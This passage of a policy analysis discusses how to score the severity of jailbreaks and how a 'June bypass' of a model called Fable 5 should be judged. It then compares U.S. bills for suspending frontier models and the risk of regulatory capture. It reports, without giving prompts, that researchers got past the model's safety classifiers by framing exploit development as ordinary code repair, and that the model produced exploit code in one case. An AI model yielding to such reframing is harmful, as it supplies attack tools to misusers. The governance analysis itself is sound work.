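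Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means four, a critical jailbreak is 64 times as serious as a low one.

The result depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

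This is a sensible way to judge a single jailbreak, but it works poorly across an industry. Suppose five developers release equally dangerous models in the same month, all with the same weakness. A jailbreak of any one model adds little to what attackers can get from the other four, so every assessor could rate its capability gain as zero, even though attackers can do far more than they could a month earlier. To avoid this, a regulator would need to fix the baseline at an earlier date or assess the models together.

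### Scoring the June bypass

The published facts support quite different scores for the method that Amazon's researchers found:

| Criterion | Reasons for a low score | Reasons for a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker public models reproduced the findings | Nobody has reported trying the method on difficult, unknown flaws |
| Breadth | The known results all came from reviewing code | It worked on several flaws, and only a technique that works on a single one scores zero |
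| Ease of weaponisation | Moussouris says the researchers needed further steps to get a working demonstration | Presenting the task as ordinary repair was enough to get past the safeguards |
| Discoverability | Amazon reported the method privately | Amazon found it within about two days of the release |

If Anthropic's replication is right, capability gain is zero and the bypass is CJS-0, whatever it scores on the other three criteria. An official who gave it even one point for capability gain would have to add the other scores, two of which could be high, so a small disagreement about capability gain can change the result a lot.

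Discoverability is also hard to score. A technique gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it is effectively public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The June bypass arguably met both descriptions. Once Moussouris had described it to journalists, a zero was no longer justifiable, so the score could have jumped within days although the model had not changed.

Anthropic also divides requests into four categories by risk, and the bypass looks more serious by this measure than by capability gain. Anthropic classes fixing simple flaws in code as benign, but exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. Fable 5 produced exploit code in one case. This was not a new capability, because every other model Anthropic tried produced the same code.

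Officials could have used the discretion the scale allows to raise the level. Anthropic's reasons for a higher level include a jailbreak exploiting a fundamental capability and taking a long time to patch. This method exploited a basic ability, and the fix took more than two weeks. Two honest assessors could therefore disagree by several levels, and the scale gives no way to tell which is right.

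Anthropic had more at stake than any other developer when it drafted these criteria. Judged by the company's own evidence, the June bypass falls at the bottom of the scale. The scale also measures how much a bypass adds to what other models can already do, which was Anthropic's position in the June dispute.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide some check on this because they are helping with the draft, and Amazon's researchers found the bypass. The ban on lowering a provisional level also limits leniency. But all four companies sell access to AI models, so they share an interest in a scale that rarely leads to a suspension. An agency could keep the four criteria but have someone else choose the baseline and assign the scores.

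### From private notice to suspension

A severity score is only useful to a government if it leads to a suitable response. Rasser proposes four:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in what misusers can do | Conditional deployment, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required fix |
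| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation to other agencies |

Before any of these, the agency would naturally send the developer a private notice with the report and ask for a reply. For a credible and acute threat, Rasser would allow a 72-hour emergency review, then a temporary order, and require independent validation and a written determination within 30 days. Courts could review an order, and it would lapse if the government missed its deadline.

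In June, the procedure might have worked as follows. Jassy calls officials on Thursday 11 June, and the agency sends Anthropic the report that day. The agency's testers rerun Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and on older models they have already examined. By Sunday they know whether the older models produce the same answers. If they do, Anthropic patches the classifier while Fable 5 stays on sale. If Fable 5 gives better answers, the agency tells Anthropic to block more security-related requests, or to limit them to approved organisations. The agency suspends the model only if the testers obtain something much more dangerous, such as a complete attack on a system that other models cannot break.

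Blocking more requests was probably a realistic option, since Anthropic says it can adjust the classifiers' margin for error. A wider margin would have annoyed programmers for a few weeks but left Fable 5 available for translation, research and insurance summaries. Nobody outside the company knows how quickly Anthropic could have made the change, or whether the change would have stopped the bypass.

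Sceptics doubt that anyone can review a frontier model in 72 hours when developers spend months testing their own. Rasser replies that an emergency review only checks a specific claim against results the agency already holds from its pre-release review. This is convincing for a case like Amazon's, where the researchers supplied their method. But Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how far an attacker could extend the method, and three days of testing may not settle that question.

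The harder problem is whether the model should stay on sale during those three days. Rasser's temporary order comes after the review, so Fable 5 would have stayed on sale until about Sunday, while officials in June wanted it withdrawn within 90 minutes. An agency could instead suspend the model during the review, in which case users would have lost access for three days rather than 19. If one report in 20 turns out to be serious, a three-day suspension is worthwhile on average only when a serious flaw would do more than 20 times as much harm per day as users suffer from losing the model. That seems unlikely for most software flaws, but it might well be true of a method for attacking hospitals or power stations.

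The 30-day deadline would also have changed less than it seems, because the written determination would have been due around mid-July, about two weeks after Fable 5 came back. The public would learn the reasons during a short suspension only if officials published at least a brief statement with the first order.

### Three bills and a leaked draft

Three serious proposals for regulating frontier models were before Congress in early December 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with the support of Representative Lori Trahan, who had since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with formal backing from both parties.

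Anthropic has also written a bill, which Politico obtained and published in October. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe its main terms. The FRONTIER details below come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026), and the revision may have changed some of them.

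| | Trigger for blocking a model | Evidence | Deadlines | Appeal | Limits on favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | The Commerce Secretary's written finding; licensed outside evaluators | Provisional orders expire after 45 days, final ones after 90 unless renewed | Expedited hearing, then federal court | Every order goes to Congress and states what would end it |
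| MONITOR | No approval for release | Independent verification organisations | – | – | Every advanced model needs approval |
| SAFE AI | Failure to meet safety standards; serious and immediate danger for emergency orders | Government evaluators inside the companies | Emergency power almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | "Due process" promised | Government-set standards for all frontier models |
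| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The department's own case to a court; evaluators who certify themselves | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours | A court decides before any block | The court gives the department no deference |

A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues do not cover in their summary of MONITOR. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) is the source for SAFE's promise of due process and gives no time limit for an order.

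None of the three congressional bills would now override stronger state laws. This is a recent change for FRONTIER, whose July version would have barred states from adding their own duties on matters such as frontier-model audits and incident reports. Policy Gradients traces that version to a draft of nearly 300 pages that critics had attacked for overriding state laws.

The four proposals also differ in what they require of evaluators. Under the July version of FRONTIER, only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, both over three years, had to keep an outside evaluator permanently. A small company could therefore train a dangerous model without one, though the emergency power would still apply. Anthropic's draft lets laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group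 LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects such evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

### What each bill would have changed on 12 June

Under FRONTIER, Lutnick would have needed at least a preliminary determination that Fable 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available", and Anthropic's replication suggests that the help in this case was publicly available elsewhere. Officials who feared a wider bypass might still have signed the order, but they would have had to state its basis and what Anthropic had to do to end it. In June, by contrast, officials reportedly gave the company conflicting conditions. The order would also have restricted the model's deployment instead of foreigners' access, so Anthropic would not have had to work out its customers' nationality.

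FRONTIER would not necessarily have brought Fable 5 back sooner. A provisional order issued on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, almost four weeks longer than the actual suspension. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing at which the department had to justify the order. The July summary gives customers no such right, so Legion LegalTech might have been no better off.

The July version also makes its procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would not rule out another order like the June one, because the June letter gave a different reason, the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would obtain the models. A department that wanted to avoid a hearing could give that reason again. The clause would be more effective if it covered any order that withdraws a frontier model from general use, whatever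 the stated reason.

MONITOR would have required approval before Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. The model would probably have received it, since the Commerce Department's agencies had reportedly cleared the launch. Amazon would then have found its bypass in an approved model. The outcome would have depended largely on how the government withdraws an approval, which can be as abrupt under a licensing system as the Commerce Department's action was.

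The evaluators that SAFE would place inside companies might have helped most on the day, because they would already have known the model and could have begun checking Amazon's claim on Thursday evening. However, the emergency power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the act's other provisions would follow 18 months later. Until then, the act could work much like the discretionary power it is meant to improve on. If Congress had passed SAFE in January 2026, Lutnick would have had the power to halt Fable 5 in June without yet having the standards to judge it.

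Anthropic's own bill would have made the most difference. The department would have had to persuade a federal court that Fable 5 could imminently cause a disaster. A handful of minor flaws would have been unlikely to meet that standard, so Fable 5 would probably have stayed on sale.

The same hurdle would apply to a truly dangerous model. The court would have to weigh the harm to the developer, its users and the public from blocking the model, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the bill does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thinks the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, and attributes this to a company protecting itself after the government targeted it. Anthropic has promised changes,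 according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), and its head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

### Abuse and capture

Officials can abuse a formal power, just as they can an improvised one. All four bills would put the Commerce Department in charge, and its secretary signed the June letter. FRONTIER would create a new under secretary for AI security, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint that official. A federal judge has found that the administration retaliated against Anthropic in the supply-chain dispute. The same officials might use a licensing law to favour one developer over another, with a stronger legal basis than they had in June.

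How easily officials could punish a developer depends on what happens when the government does nothing. If a developer needs approval, officials can punish it by leaving its application unanswered, and there may be no decision for a court to review. Under FRONTIER's emergency power, a model stays on sale until the secretary signs an order giving reasons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that limits officials further, with a compulsory test by CAISI before release but no power to block the model. A developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. This protects companies from deliberate delay, but it lets untested models through when the testers are too busy to finish on time.

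CAISI's staff may often be overworked. According to Rasser, it has about 30 employees and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. If five laboratories each released an important model every two months and each review took 30 days, CAISI would have two or three reviews under way at any time, with about 12 people for each if nobody did anything else. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need $84 million a year.

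The opposite danger is that the industry captures its regulator. Rasser argues that the June shutdown was a case of capture, because it followed from a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary, without independent validation or a public record. His conclusion that a statutory agency would carry strictly less risk is too strong. The competitor, Amazon, is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, so its motive is unclear. And a captured agency with permanent powers could favour the same companies year after year, while the June order affected one developer for less than three weeks.

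His safeguards are better than that comparison. They include fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders, published findings, several competing evaluators, limits on moving between the agency and the industry, and a date on which the agency closes unless Congress renews it. He also wants Congress, rather than the companies, to fund the agency. The source of funding would matter a good deal because Anthropic has offered the government staff and computing power, and an agency that needs this help to examine Anthropic's next model will find it harder to rule against the company.
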